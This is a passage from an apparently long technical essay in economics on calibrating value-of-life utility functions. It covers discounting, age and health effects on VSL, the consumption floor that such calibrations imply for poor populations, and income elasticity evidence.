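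The VSL and consumption should also come from the same year. For 2023, the Department of Transportation's VSL of $13.2 million and consumption of $56,000 give a v of 5.9. The EPA and OECD figures are in 2022 dollars, and raising them by about 4 percent for inflation gives a v of 5.0 and 4.0, respectively. Using $40,000 for consumption with the department's 2023 VSL would raise v to 8.25, even though people's valuation of life would not have changed.

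The VSL and the consumption figure should also describe the same people. Wage studies measure the VSL of workers, while consumption per person is an average that includes children and retired people. If the workers behind a $10 million VSL consume $50,000 each, their v is 5, and dividing by a per-person average of $40,000 overstates it by a quarter. Broughel's *Rethinking the Value of Life* criticises agencies for using one average VSL for everyone, because doing so breaks the link to the preferences of the people a policy affects. A modeller who divides one group's VSL by another group's consumption has a similar problem.

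The VSL and the consumption figure should also both be averages or both be medians. The OECD estimates that the VSL of an American household with median income is 80 percent of the average, or $6.8 million instead of $8.5 million. If median consumption is also 80 percent of the average, v is the same either way. Dividing the median VSL by average consumption would make v a fifth too low.

American figures are a poor fit for a model of all humanity. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a global average VSL for 2024 of 3.76 million international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Over 40 years, this is $94,000 a year. The right denominator for this figure is world consumption per person, in the same international dollars. Dividing it by American consumption of $56,000 would give a v of 1.7,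 which would not be accurate for either Americans or the world.

The table below gives v for three VSLs, assuming 40 years of life left and no discounting. The Department of Transportation's latest figure is close to the VSL in the bottom row. The VSL in the top row allows for some publication bias, though less than the largest published corrections do. Tripling the VSL triples v, while raising consumption from $40,000 to $56,000 lowers v by 29 percent.

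| VSL | Value of a life-year | v with consumption of $40,000 | v with consumption of $56,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $125,000 | 3.13 | 2.23 |
| $10 million | $250,000 | 6.25 | 4.46 |
| $15 million | $375,000 | 9.38 | 6.70 |

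## Converting the value of a life into the value of a year

Dividing a VSL of $10 million by 40 years to get $250,000 a year is a shortcut that weights every year equally, whereas most models give later years less weight. If the total is still $10 million, the near years must be worth more than $250,000 each, so discounting raises v and therefore the intercept ū. Growing consumption and an uncertain length of life also change the result.

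### Giving later years less weight

At a discount rate of 2 percent, next year counts for 98 percent of a year and the fortieth for 45 percent. Adding up all forty weights gives 27.4, so the person's remaining life is worth 27.4 full years, and each full year is worth $10 million divided by 27.4. For any discount rate r, the sum of the weights is

A(r) = [1 − (1 + r)^(−40)]/r

| Discount rate | Forty years count as | Value of a life-year | v with consumption of $40,000 |
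|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 years | $250,000 | 6.25 |
| 1% | 32.8 years | $305,000 | 7.6 |
| 2% | 27.4 years | $366,000 | 9.1 |
| 3% | 23.1 years | $433,000 | 10.8 |

Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails* (2024), use this formula with a discount rate of 3 percent. Discounting at 3 percent rather than not at all raises v by almost three-quarters, about as much as raising the VSL from $10 million to $17 million.

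Uncertainty about the length of life raises the value of a life-year a little further. Suppose someone has an equal chance of living 20 or 60 more years, which is still 40 on average. Discounted at 3 percent, 20 years count as 14.9 and 60 years as 27.7, so the average is 21.3 instead of 23.1, and a life-year is worth $470,000 instead of $433,000. The extra years in a long life come late and are discounted heavily, so they don't make up for the years lost in a short one. Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, notes that economists often overlook this effect and discount a fixed term equal to life expectancy.

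Distant years can be worth little in Murphy and Topel's calculations. Between 1900 and 2000, the life expectancy of a 30-year-old American man rose by 11.3 years. Murphy and Topel estimate that this gain is worth about $1 million to him, or less than $90,000 per added year, although they value a year of life at age 50 at more than $350,000. The figure is lower because most of the added years come in old age, so their value is discounted over decades, and because they assume that people in poor health get less out of a year.

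### Solving for the intercept over a whole lifetime

If consumption grows, flow utility grows too, so the years differ in value and the modeller can't just divide the VSL by their number. She can instead solve for ū from the discounted sum of flow utility over the whole lifetime. With today's annual consumption as the unit, marginal utility today is 1, so this sum equals the VSL measured in years of consumption. At consumption of $40,000 a year, a VSL of $10 million is 250 years of consumption.

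Suppose γ is 2, the discount rate on utility is 1 percent, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and the person is certain to live 40 more years. Flow utility in each year is ū − 1/c. The first part, ū, is the same every year, so its discounted sum is 32.8ū. The second part, 1/c, shrinks by about 2 percent a year as consumption grows, and discounting takes off another 1 percent. Its sum is therefore about the same as forty years discounted at 3 percent, or 23.1. This gives

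250 = 32.8ū − 23.1

so ū is about 8.3. Flow utility today is ū − 1, so v is about 7.3.

If ρ is the discount rate on utility and g is the growth rate of consumption, the general solution for γ above 1 is approximately

ū = [VSL/c + A(ρ + (γ−1)g)/(γ−1)] ÷ A(ρ)

Without growth, the same discount rate gave a v of 7.6. Growth lowers v because it makes later years better than the present one, so the present year accounts for a smaller share of the same total. But the effect is small, and about the same size at other curvatures. v would be 7.2 with logarithmic utility and 7.4 with γ at 3.

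A modeller who starts from a VSL of $10 million and uses the shortcut would take v as 6, and therefore ū as 7. Calculating the VSL back from this intercept gives 7 × 32.8 − 23.1, or about 207 years of consumption. That is $8.3 million, a sixth less than the original figure.

### Money and utility need different discount rates

The 1 percent in this calculation is a discount rate on utility. It measures impatience, or how much less a given amount of wellbeing counts because it comes a year later. Interest rates and the discount rates government agencies use apply to money instead. They are usually higher because people expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less.

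With γ at 2 and growth of 2 percent, marginal utility falls by about 4 percent a year. Adding 1 percent for impatience gives a money rate of about 5 percent. In general, for a person who can borrow and save freely, the two rates are related by

r = ρ + γg

Either rate gives the right answer if the modeller applies it to the right quantity. In the example, a year of life is worth about $293,000 to the person today and about $1.5 million in the fortieth year, by which time consumption has more than doubled. Discounting these rising dollar values at 5 percent gives $10 million. Discounting flow utility at 1 percent and dividing by today's marginal utility gives the same amount.

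Murphy and Topel value each future year in dollars, multiply by the chance of being alive, and discount at the interest rate, r. The rate of time preference, ρ, does not appear in their formula. Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2018), in *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life*, start from utility discounted at ρ and show why the discount rate becomes r when utility is converted into money. Someone who can borrow and save will plan her spending so that marginal utility falls at the rate r − ρ. Dividing each year's utility by that year's marginal utility therefore replaces ρ with r.

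Applying a discount rate meant for money to utility can nearly double the calculated value of a life-year. In the example, discounting flow utility at 5 percent would give a v of about 14 instead of 7.3, because the modeller would be counting the falling value of money twice, once in the discount rate and once in the curvature of the utility function.

A less obvious version of this mistake is to put a value of a life-year from a regulatory study into a growth model. The $433,000 in the first table assumes a 3 percent money rate and a dollar value per year that never rises. In a growth model with a utility discount rate of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, a v of 10.8 implies a VSL of $14.6 million.

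### When the model's death rate doesn't match the calibration

Jones derives a v of 6 by assuming a person has 40 years left to live. In the second model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where AI can lengthen lives, he sets the death rate without AI at 1 percent a year. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so everyone in the model, including a 40-year-old, can expect to live another 100 years.

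With no discounting or growth, a v of 6 over 100 years would make a life worth 600 years of consumption, or $24 million. Jones's discounting removes most of the excess. His 1 percent discount rate and the death rate together reduce the weight on later years by about 2 percent a year, so the weights add up to 50 years. With consumption growth of 2 percent, the weights for the 1/c term add up to 25 years. With γ at 2, the VSL is therefore 7 × 50 − 25, or 325 years of consumption. At $40,000 a year, this is $13 million, almost a third too high.

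That figure treats the 1 percent as each person's own discount rate. But Jones's rate is for society as a whole and is net of the birth rate, since a growing population gives the future more weight. If births were also 1 percent a year, each person's own discount rate would be 2 percent, and the same v of 6 would imply a VSL of only $8.5 million. A person's willingness to pay for her own safety doesn't depend on how many other people are born, so the modeller should leave births out of the VSL calculation.

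If we again take the 1 percent as people's own rate, one way to repair the model is to keep the death rate and re-solve for ū. This gives ū = (250 + 25)/50 = 5.5 and v = 4.5. The VSL is now correct, but only because the value of each year is too low, which offsets the extra 60 years.

A better fix is to give people in the model the same remaining life expectancy as the people whose VSL it uses. A death rate of 2.5 percent lowers remaining life expectancy to 40 years and gives a ū of 9.4 and a v of 8.4. This v is higher than the 7.3 for 40 certain years because a constant death rate spreads deaths over a very wide range of ages. At that rate, 22 percent of 40-year-olds die before they turn 50, and 29 percent are still alive at 90. With realistic death rates, which are low at 40 and rise steeply in old age, v would be much closer to 7.3.

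Jones (2025) avoids part of the problem, because his model of spending on AI safety uses the value of a whole remaining life rather than the value of a year. But the risk in that model arrives after ten years, when someone who is 40 now has 30 years left, so he reduces her VSL from $10 million to $7.5 million. This assumes that VSL falls in proportion to the years a person has left.

### How VSL changes with age

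Wage studies don't show VSL declining steadily with age. *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2008) matches workers with the death rates for their own age group. It estimates that VSL in 2000 was $3.7 million for workers aged 18 to 24, $9.7 million for those aged 35 to 44 and $3.4 million for those aged 55 to 62.

Comparing workers of different ages in a single year mixes the effect of age with that of generation, since older workers also grew up in poorer times. Adjusting for year of birth makes the decline in VSL much smaller. In Kniesner and Viscusi's update of the adjusted figures to 2022 dollars, VSL rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62.

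Murphy and Topel use a calibrated model and get a different curve. They set the average VSL between ages 25 and 55 at $6.3 million, and use data on wages and consumption to work out how the value of a year changes over a lifetime. Their VSL peaks at about $7 million near age 30 and falls to $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70. The value of a year rises until about 50, as wages grow, and falls by more than half by age 80. VSL peaks earlier than the value of a year because a 30-year-old has her most valuable years ahead of her.

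Few people over 65 work, so their VSL is hard to estimate from wages. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha (2024), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors*, used medical spending instead. If a patient is roughly indifferent between keeping $200 and paying it towards extra treatment that cuts her risk of death by 1 in 5,000, her VSL is about $1 million. The study covered 22,206 retired Americans aged 67 and over. Their care cost $16,544 a year on average, of which they paid $2,617 themselves.

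Sick people spend more on care and are also more likely to die, so a simple comparison makes treatment look harmful. To avoid this, Ketcham and colleagues used regional differences in how much care doctors provide, which they measured from the spending of people who moved. They found that an extra $1,000 of care cut the chance of dying in the following year by 0.19 percentage points on average. The implied VSL was $930,000 at age 67, $324,000 at 77 and $123,000 at 87.

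VSL is unlikely to fall from $9.4 million at 62 to under $1 million at 67, so much of the gap must come from the methods. The 95 percent confidence band for the estimate at 67 extends to about $5 million. Treatment also takes time and causes pain and side effects, so a method that counts only patients' money will understate what they give up to live longer. But some care makes people more comfortable without extending their lives, which would make the estimates too high. Ketcham and colleagues found that accounting for patients who relied on others' advice or misunderstood their insurance changed the average VSL by less than 10 percent. The house-price evidence for 67-year-olds also suggests a VSL well below the official figures.

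Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 surveys and found them split on whether older people would pay less to reduce their risk of death. In one survey on asthma treatment that Kniesner and Viscusi describe, VSL was still $9.4 million at age 66 and $4.9 million at 85.

### Testing a constant value per life-year

Hammitt shows that VSL and the value of a life-year cannot both be constant across ages, because people have fewer years left as they get older. Holding the wrong one constant can cause large errors. If a regulator correctly measures both at age 40 and then holds one of them fixed, the value it calculates for a brief cut in risk at birth or at age 80 can differ from the value at 40 by a factor of three. For a lasting cut in risk, the factor can exceed ten.

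The table below shows what VSL would be at other ages if every year were worth the same, starting from a VSL of $12 million at age 40, Kniesner and Viscusi's average for workers. The figures for years left also come from Kniesner and Viscusi. The last column gives the closest available estimates.

| Age | Years left | VSL with equal years, no discounting | VSL with equal years, 3% discounting | Estimated VSL |
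|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 | $17.8 million | $14.4 million | $6.1 million at 18 (wages) |
| 40 | 39 | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $14.3 million at 46 (wages) |
| 60 | 22.2 | $6.7 million | $8.4 million | $9.4 million at 62 (wages) |
| 75 | 11.6 | $3.6 million | $5.1 million | $0.3 million at 77 (medical spending) |
| 85 | 6.1 | $1.9 million | $2.9 million | $4.9 million at 85 (survey); $0.1 million at 87 (medical spending) |

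Assuming that every year of life has the same value, with future years discounted, works fairly well for workers between 40 and 60 but overstates the VSL of young adults by more than a factor of two. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that a life-year is worth $516,000 on average, with a peak of $686,000 at age 54. The same formula gives only about $220,000 for an 18-year-old with 60 years left.

The evidence for children comes mostly from their parents. A newborn has almost twice as many years left as a 40-year-old, so if every year had the same value, the newborn's VSL would be almost twice as high without discounting. But in one study of car safety, parents' use of child seats implied a VSL of $6.4 million to $11.5 million for children, within the range implied by adults' own use of seat belts.

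The evidence for old age is too contradictory to settle the matter. Ketcham and colleagues' figures imply that a life-year is worth just under $70,000 at 67 and $24,000 at 87, a fall of about two-thirds. The asthma survey implies about $800,000 at 85, even before discounting. An earlier version of the medical-spending study, *Valuing Statistical Life Using Seniors' Medical Spending* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2023), extended its curve for seniors back to people in their early 40s and arrived at $6 million to $10 million, close to the wage estimates. Ketcham and colleagues call this speculative, since they had no data for more than 20 of the years the curve covers.

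None of this refutes a model with a constant ū, because such a model fixes only the utility of a year at a given level of consumption. The value of that year in money also depends on marginal utility. Suppose an 18-year-old consumes half as much as a 46-year-old and cannot borrow against her future earnings. If γ is 2, her marginal utility is four times as high, so even if her remaining life contained 50 percent more utility, her VSL would be only 38 percent (1.5/4) of the older worker's, compared with 43 percent in the wage estimates.

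Lower consumption can also explain part of the decline in old age. If a 67-year-old consumes 30 percent less than she did at 40, her marginal utility has doubled. Combined with her fewer remaining years, this would reduce a VSL of $10 million at 40 to about $3 million, which is three times Ketcham and colleagues' estimate but within their confidence band.

The inverted U is therefore a good reason not to divide a VSL from one age group by the remaining years of another. Jones's reduction from $10 million to $7.5 million over ten years is probably too steep for a 40-year-old, since VSL rises until age 46 in the wage evidence. But the error would be small compared with the disagreement about VSL itself.

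### Health and the value of a life

Illness could affect VSL by shortening the life that a person would pay to protect and by making each year less pleasant. In Murphy and Topel's model, the second effect cancels out because they assume that poor health reduces flow utility and marginal utility by the same proportion. A person with a lifelong disability gets less from each year but also less from each dollar, so her VSL is the same as anyone else's. They cite a report to the EPA from 2000, which found no published study in which people with chronic illnesses would pay less for a longer life.

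Ketcham and colleagues have since found that VSL differs greatly with health. Among 67-year-olds, it was just under $2 million for people who described their health as excellent, $600,000 for those in good health, and about $100,000 for those in poor health. People in better health also tend to have more education, and VSL rises with education and income too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of illness.

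Bauer and colleagues argue that falling ill can raise a person's VSL. Someone who learns that she has fewer years left can spend her savings faster, unless she has put them into an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life. Higher consumption lowers her marginal utility, so she is willing to pay more for the same reduction in risk. For example, if illness cuts her remaining lifetime utility by 30 percent but she raises her consumption by 25 percent, her marginal utility falls by 36 percent when γ is 2. Her VSL is then 0.70/0.64 times its earlier value, an increase of about 9 percent.

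In simulations from Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif's *Health Risk and the Value of Life* (2023), a 70-year-old's VSL rises from $2.4 million to $3.0 million after an illness that shortens her life expectancy by nearly seven years. Per quality-adjusted life-year, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, the sickest 70-year-olds would pay 2.4 times as much as healthy ones to reduce their risk of death.

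These results are compatible with Ketcham and colleagues' findings because the two studies make different comparisons. Bauer and colleagues compare the same person before and after bad news, with the same savings, while Ketcham and colleagues compare different people, many of whom have been ill and had less money for years. In the simulations, illness raises VSL through higher spending, so a modeller who fitted ū to a patient's new VSL but her old consumption would conclude that life had become more valuable to her when she had only started spending more.

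## Checking the income below which the model says death is better

Economists usually fit the intercept ū to people with ordinary American incomes, but the utility function also puts a value on life at every other level of consumption. When γ is 1 or more, flow utility is negative below some level of consumption, called the consumption floor, and the model implies that a person living below it would be better off dead. The floor can be calculated in one line. Many calibrations that look sensible for Americans have a floor above the incomes of billions of people.

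### Calculating the floor

Let consumption be 1 for the person whose VSL the modeller used. With γ above 1, flow utility is zero when ū equals c^(1−γ)/(γ−1). Replacing ū with v + 1/(γ−1) and solving for c gives the floor as a share of that person's consumption:

c = [1 + (γ−1)v]^(−1/(γ−1)), if γ is above 1

c = e^(−v), if γ is 1

With γ at 2, this is just 1/(1 + v), so a v of 6 puts the floor at one-seventh of average American consumption.

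| Curvature γ | Floor as a share of US consumption | Floor with US consumption at $40,000 | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | $99 | $0.27 |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | $2,500 | $7 |
| 2 | 14.3% | $5,714 | $16 |
| 3 | 27.7% | $11,094 | $30 |
| 5 | 44.7% | $17,889 | $49 |

Flow utility is 6 at $40,000 in every row, but below that it falls faster when γ is higher. Halving consumption to $20,000 lowers utility by 0.7 units when γ is 1, by 1 unit when γ is 2 and by 1.5 units when γ is 3. Halving it again, to $10,000, lowers utility by another 0.7, 2 and 6 units. When γ is 3, the second halving alone lowers utility by as much as the full gap between the American's life at $40,000 and death.

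A lower VSL raises the floor. With γ at 2 and consumption of $40,000, cutting the VSL from $10 million to $5 million raises the floor from $5,500 to $9,700. So a modeller who lowers the VSL to correct for publication bias makes this problem worse. Higher consumption also raises the floor. With the VSL still at $10 million, consumption of $56,000 gives a floor of about $10,200, nearly twice as high, because v falls while the consumption it is compared with rises.

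### Who falls below it

The floor is in American prices, and a dollar buys more in Malawi than in the United States, so the comparison needs consumption figures that adjust for price differences between countries. *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (Jones and Klenow, 2016), part of a study comparing welfare across countries, gives the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life in 13 countries, both in 2007 dollars and in years of consumption. Dividing the dollar value by the number of years gives price-adjusted annual consumption at age 40, mostly from surveys in the early and mid-2000s. The last two columns of the table apply the calibration with a v of 6 for the average American.

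| Country | Consumption at age 40 | Share of US level | v with γ = 2 | v with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34,500 | 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Spain | $17,900 | 52% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Russia | $14,300 | 41% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Mexico | $9,900 | 29% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Brazil | $6,700 | 19% | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| South Africa | $4,900 | 14% | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| China | $2,700 | 8% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| India | $2,100 | 6% | −0.6 | −0.5 |
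| Malawi | about $800 | 2% | −0.8 | −0.5 |

With γ at 2, the average 40-year-old in China, India and Malawi was below the floor, and so was the average Indonesian, who consumed about $2,700. Those four countries had more than 2.6 billion people at the time, about two-fifths of the world's population. Most of those people were probably below the floor, since a few rich households pull the average above what a typical person consumes.

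China has since grown much richer. But most people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, which together have over 3 billion inhabitants, still consume less than a seventh of the American average. With γ at 2, the model therefore implies that roughly 3 billion people today would be better off dead. With γ at 3, that number would rise to well over half of humanity. With γ at 5, even poor families in the United States would fall below the floor.

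Logarithmic utility has the opposite fault. Its floor of 27 cents a day is less than anyone needs to stay alive, so some lives that would end in starvation count as worth living under the model. This matters much less in practice because hardly anybody has an income that low for long.

Jones and Klenow point out that negative flow utility today doesn't always mean that the model puts a negative value on a whole life. With γ at 2, someone who consumes a tenth of the American average has a flow utility of 7 − 10, or −3. If her consumption never changes, her flow utility over the next 40 years adds up to −120. If it grows by 5 percent a year, she passes the floor after about seven years, and the 40-year total is roughly +107. Growth like this may describe the lives of many young Chinese workers in 2002, but the argument applies much less to people in countries that have stayed poor.

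### Where a person would trade survival for consumption

A second threshold lies above the floor. Rosen showed that a person can prefer life to death and still be willing to give up some of her chance of survival for more consumption. This happens when v is between zero and one.

Suppose ten people share a stock of goods that gives each $8,000 to consume, a fifth of the American average. With γ at 2 and ū at 7, each has a flow utility of 7 − 5, or 2, so the group's total is 20. If three of them died, the other seven could each consume $11,429. Their flow utility would be 3.5, for a total of 24.5. All ten would therefore prefer drawing lots for three to die over everyone living on $8,000. Three deaths gives the highest total, since two or four would each give 24.

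The threshold is where v equals 1. With γ at 2, that is 2/7 of American consumption, or $11,429, which is also what each of the seven survivors ends up with. With γ at 3 it is about $19,200, and with logarithmic utility about $270. Below the threshold, people in Rosen's model won't pay anything for safety, because they're already taking as much risk as they want. If some hazard had already killed one of the ten, the other nine would draw lots for two more deaths instead of three.

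Jones gives a simpler reason to think v should not be below 1, which is that anyone would give up a year's consumption to have that year's consumption. Someone with a v of 0.4 would refuse to give up $8,000 of existing wealth for a year of life, even though the year would come with $8,000 of consumption.

The argument for drawing lots assumes that the dead leave goods behind. It fails if each of the ten earns her $8,000 by working, because a death then frees nothing for the others. A worker who consumes all she earns values a year of life at v times her consumption, or $3,200 in the example, so she would still pay something for safety. The first threshold therefore applies to everyone, but the second has little bearing on labourers who live from day to day. It matters more for people who live off savings or a fixed inheritance, and for a planner who can share out the resources of the dead.

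Hall and Jones discuss both problems. They note that when flow utility is negative, the usual conditions for a best plan no longer pick out a maximum. The first problem doesn't arise in their work because their model describes the United States from 1950 onwards, so ū never had to keep flow utility positive at incomes like Malawi's. The second doesn't arise because the planner chooses the death rate as well as consumption, and would already have taken any gain from a higher death rate.

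### How v differs between rich and poor people

Jones plots v against consumption, with one curve for each value of γ. All the curves pass through v = 6 at today's American average and diverge on either side. With logarithmic utility, the curve is nearly flat. When γ is 2, it is a straight line, v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to the American average, and it reaches zero at one-seventh of that average. When γ is 3, v rises with the square of consumption.

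| Consumption relative to US average | v with γ = 1 | v with γ = 2 | v with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| One-quarter | 4.6 | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| Half | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Five times | 7.6 | 34 | 162 |

The top of the table is about as hard to believe as the bottom. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $200,000 a year values each year of life at 34 times that, or $6.8 million, which gives a VSL of $272 million over 40 years. With γ at 3, the VSL would be about $1.3 billion. Jones uses the plot to explain why rich and poor people may disagree about gambling on AI. The same curves also show that a single American VSL determines little of the function, since it fixes only the point where they cross.

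### How other studies have handled it

Becker and colleagues avoided a high floor by keeping γ at 0.8. With their intercept of −14.97, flow utility is zero when c^0.2/0.2 equals 14.97, at about $240 a year. When γ is below 1, a high enough value of life removes the floor. With γ at 0.8, this happens once v reaches 5. A v of 6 would give someone with no consumption a flow utility of 1, which is unrealistic but harmless in a model where everyone consumes something.

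Jones and Klenow use logarithmic utility in their main results and set ū so that an American's remaining life at age 40 is worth about $6 million. The remaining life of an average 40-year-old is then worth 170 years of consumption in the United States, 53 in India and 12.6 in Malawi. If the Malawian has another 25 years to live, each of those years is worth about half a year's consumption, which is below Rosen's second threshold even with this calibration. They concede that some of their parameter values gave negative flow utility to some people in the poorest countries, and that this may understate welfare there.

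Another approach is to choose the floor first and derive the value of life from it. Murphy and Topel set the floor for Americans at 5 percent of full consumption, which includes the value of leisure. *The value of longevity* (Martínez 2022) extends their method to most of the world's countries and raises the floor from 5 percent of the country's own consumption in the richest country to 20 percent in the poorest. The floor is 5 percent in the United States, 11 percent in Spain, 16 percent in Chile and 20 percent in Mozambique. Both papers use a curvature of about 0.9, at which a floor of 5 percent of consumption implies a v of 2.6 and a floor of 20 percent implies a v of 1.5.

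In this method, the floor is a fraction of average consumption in each country, so the average person is always above it. Martínez finds that a year of life is worth 75 percent of output per worker in Australia, 103 percent in Argentina and Brazil, and 133 percent in Senegal. With γ at 2, Jones finds the opposite pattern, in which a year is worth less relative to consumption in poorer countries. Neither pattern is based on observed choices by poor people. Jones's comes from extending an American utility function to lower incomes, and Martínez's comes largely from assuming that subsistence costs less in poor countries.

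### What very poor people would pay to survive

Direct evidence is scarce. Martínez cites a search by Robinson and colleagues of 20 years of VSL research, which found studies for only 15 countries, all high- or middle-income. Published VSLs for low-income countries, such as Masterman and Viscusi's range of $107,000 to $420,000, come from scaling down an American figure by income. This scaling always produces a positive VSL, so these numbers can't be used to test whether very poor people value survival.

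The best evidence comes from rural Kenya. Jones and Klenow cite Kremer, Leino, Miguel and Zwane, who used the value families placed on clean water to estimate that they would pay between $769 and $3,006 to prevent a child's death. Families this poor were giving up something they needed so that their children would live, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which the children would be better off dead.

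The amount is very small, though. Suppose a family consumes $500 per person a year and the child would live another 50 years. The estimates then equal 1.5 to 6 years of consumption, which gives a v of 0.03 to 0.12. Logarithmic utility with a v of 6 for Americans would give a v of about 1.6 at that income. So the Kenyan estimates contradict the negative v that a γ of 2 produces, but they support the idea that v is far lower for the very poor than for Americans.

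Parents' payments for cleaner water are also a weak guide to how good their children's lives are. Parents who don't know how many deaths dirty water causes will pay too little to prevent them, and a family with no savings can't pay much for anything. Parents may also want a child to live for reasons other than the child's wellbeing. Life-satisfaction surveys don't depend on what people can afford, but using them requires deciding which score is as bad as death.

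### Repairing the calibration

One repair is to give the utility function less curvature at low consumption. Suppose γ is 2 above half of average American consumption and 1 below it, with the two pieces joined so that marginal utility doesn't jump. The floor then falls from $5,700 to about $1,600. Nothing changes for people who consume more than $20,000, so the model still describes Americans' choices about safety and growth in the same way. But the result depends heavily on where γ changes. If it changes at a quarter of average American consumption instead, the floor is still $4,700.

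In a more extreme version, based on Rosen's lottery, if people below the second threshold could draw lots, their expected utility would follow a straight line from zero at no consumption to 3.5 at $11,429. Nobody would then be better off dead, and v would be exactly 1 for everyone on the line. But an extra dollar would add as much utility at $500 a year as at $11,000, which defeats the purpose of using a curved utility function to compare rich and poor.

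The evidence on saving also counts against this repair. Martínez cites a meta-analysis by Havranek and colleagues, which found that poorer populations are less willing to move consumption from one year to another, plausibly because they have so little to spare. In the standard utility function, this implies more curvature near subsistence, which would raise the floor.

Alternatively, the modeller can fit a separate intercept for each country. Someone who consumes $2,000 a year has a consumption term of −20 when γ is 2. To give her a v of 3, ū has to be 80 instead of 7, which makes her flow utility 60, ten times the average American's 6. This is harmless if the model is only used to predict what people in her country would pay for safety. But a planner who added up utility across countries would save one such person rather than nine average Americans, only because she is poor. The separate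 intercepts also imply that a Malawian's utility function changes when she moves to the United States.

A less drastic option is to keep one intercept for everyone but fit it to world data. The global average VSL from Pega and colleagues comes to $94,000 for each of 40 years. If average world consumption were $12,000 in the same prices, v would be 7.8, and with γ at 2 the floor would be about $1,400. The poorest people would still fall below that floor, and the global VSL relies on scaling from countries that have studies to those that don't.

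Poor people may also have more than measured consumption includes. Surveys may miss the value of home-cooked meals and childcare, and household spending doesn't include clean air, safety from crime or the company of a large family. Jones and Klenow acknowledge most of these gaps, and add that prices may be lower in poor areas of a country, in which case spending understates what poor households consume. If everyone had $5,000 a year of such goods on top of measured consumption, and the value of an American life-year stayed at $240,000, the floor with γ at 2 would drop to about $2,100 of measured consumption. But the $5,000 is invented, and a modeller who is free to choose the amount can put the floor almost anywhere. Some of the missing goods are also probably worth more in rich countries, where air and water are often cleaner.

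Goods that don't depend on income, such as friendship, can't remove the floor. They are already part of ū. When γ is 2, the term −1/c falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so it eventually outweighs any fixed ū.

The last option is to keep the calibration but not apply it to people much poorer than those from whom the VSL was estimated. Jones can do this easily, since consumption in his models starts at the American average and only rises, so his results never use the part of the curve near the floor. But this limits the model to a choice made by and for Americans. A new technology that risked everyone's life would also endanger billions of people below the floor, and if the modeller included them at their calibrated utility, their deaths would count as a benefit.

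## Checking the calibration against rising incomes and health spending

A calibrated utility function also predicts how much more people will pay for safety as they get richer, and the prediction depends mostly on the curvature γ. Economists can compare this prediction with wages in different decades, VSLs in richer and poorer places, and the share of income countries spend on health.

### How fast the value of a life-year should rise

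Suppose a person's consumption rises by 1 percent. Her flow utility is v times u′(c)c, so it rises by 1/v percent, while her marginal utility falls by γ percent. A life-year is worth flow utility divided by marginal utility, so its value rises by the sum of the two:

income elasticity = γ + 1/v

If her remaining lifespan stays the same and she consumes 1 percent more in every future year, her VSL rises by the same percentage. The table shows the elasticity when v is 6 and consumption is $40,000, and what a life-year would be worth if consumption doubled.

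| Curvature γ | Income elasticity today | Value of a life-year today | After consumption doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | $240,000 | $535,000 |
| 2 | 2.17 | $240,000 | $1.04 million |
| 3 | 3.17 | $240,000 | $2.04 million |

The elasticity exceeds γ whenever being alive is better than being dead, because 1/v is then positive. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, describe this as one of the few limits that standard theory places on the elasticity, though it need not hold if people can vary their working hours.

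Government agencies often assume an elasticity of 1, so that VSL grows in proportion to income. If v is 6, this requires a γ of 5/6 (about 0.83). The term 1/(1−γ) in the formula for v then equals 6, so the intercept ū must be zero. This is Usher's utility function, in which v is the same at every income. A modeller who fits ū with γ at 2 and then lets VSL grow in proportion to income is using two incompatible utility functions.

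### Comparing people with different incomes

Most estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life come from comparing richer and poorer people, or studies from richer and poorer countries, and they are far below the 2.17 that goes with a γ of 2. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 wage studies from ten countries and found an elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) found 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly more than 1 elsewhere. *Income elasticity of global values of a statistical life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found similar elasticities using surveys, about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

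The largest dataset is in the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, with 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. The elasticity is 1.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.55. The OECD also notes that its recommended VSLs for the United States and the European Union are almost the same, at $8.5 million and $8.4 million, even though Americans are significantly richer. If Europeans consumed a third less than Americans, a calibration with γ = 2 would predict a European VSL of only $3.5 million.

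Elasticities this low are hard to reconcile with other evidence on curvature. An elasticity of 0.55 requires a γ below 0.55, but estimates from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply are usually above 1. With v at 6, γ would have to be 0.38, and doubling someone's consumption would then lower the value of another dollar by only 23 percent.

Part of the gap probably comes from how researchers measure income. Someone who earns more for one year doesn't treat her life as more valuable, so comparing VSLs with a single year's income understates the effect of being permanently richer. Many wage and survey studies don't report their participants' income, which is why the OECD uses GDP per person. Studies from different countries also use different methods. But these problems would have to be severe to turn a true elasticity above 2 into an estimate of 1.1.

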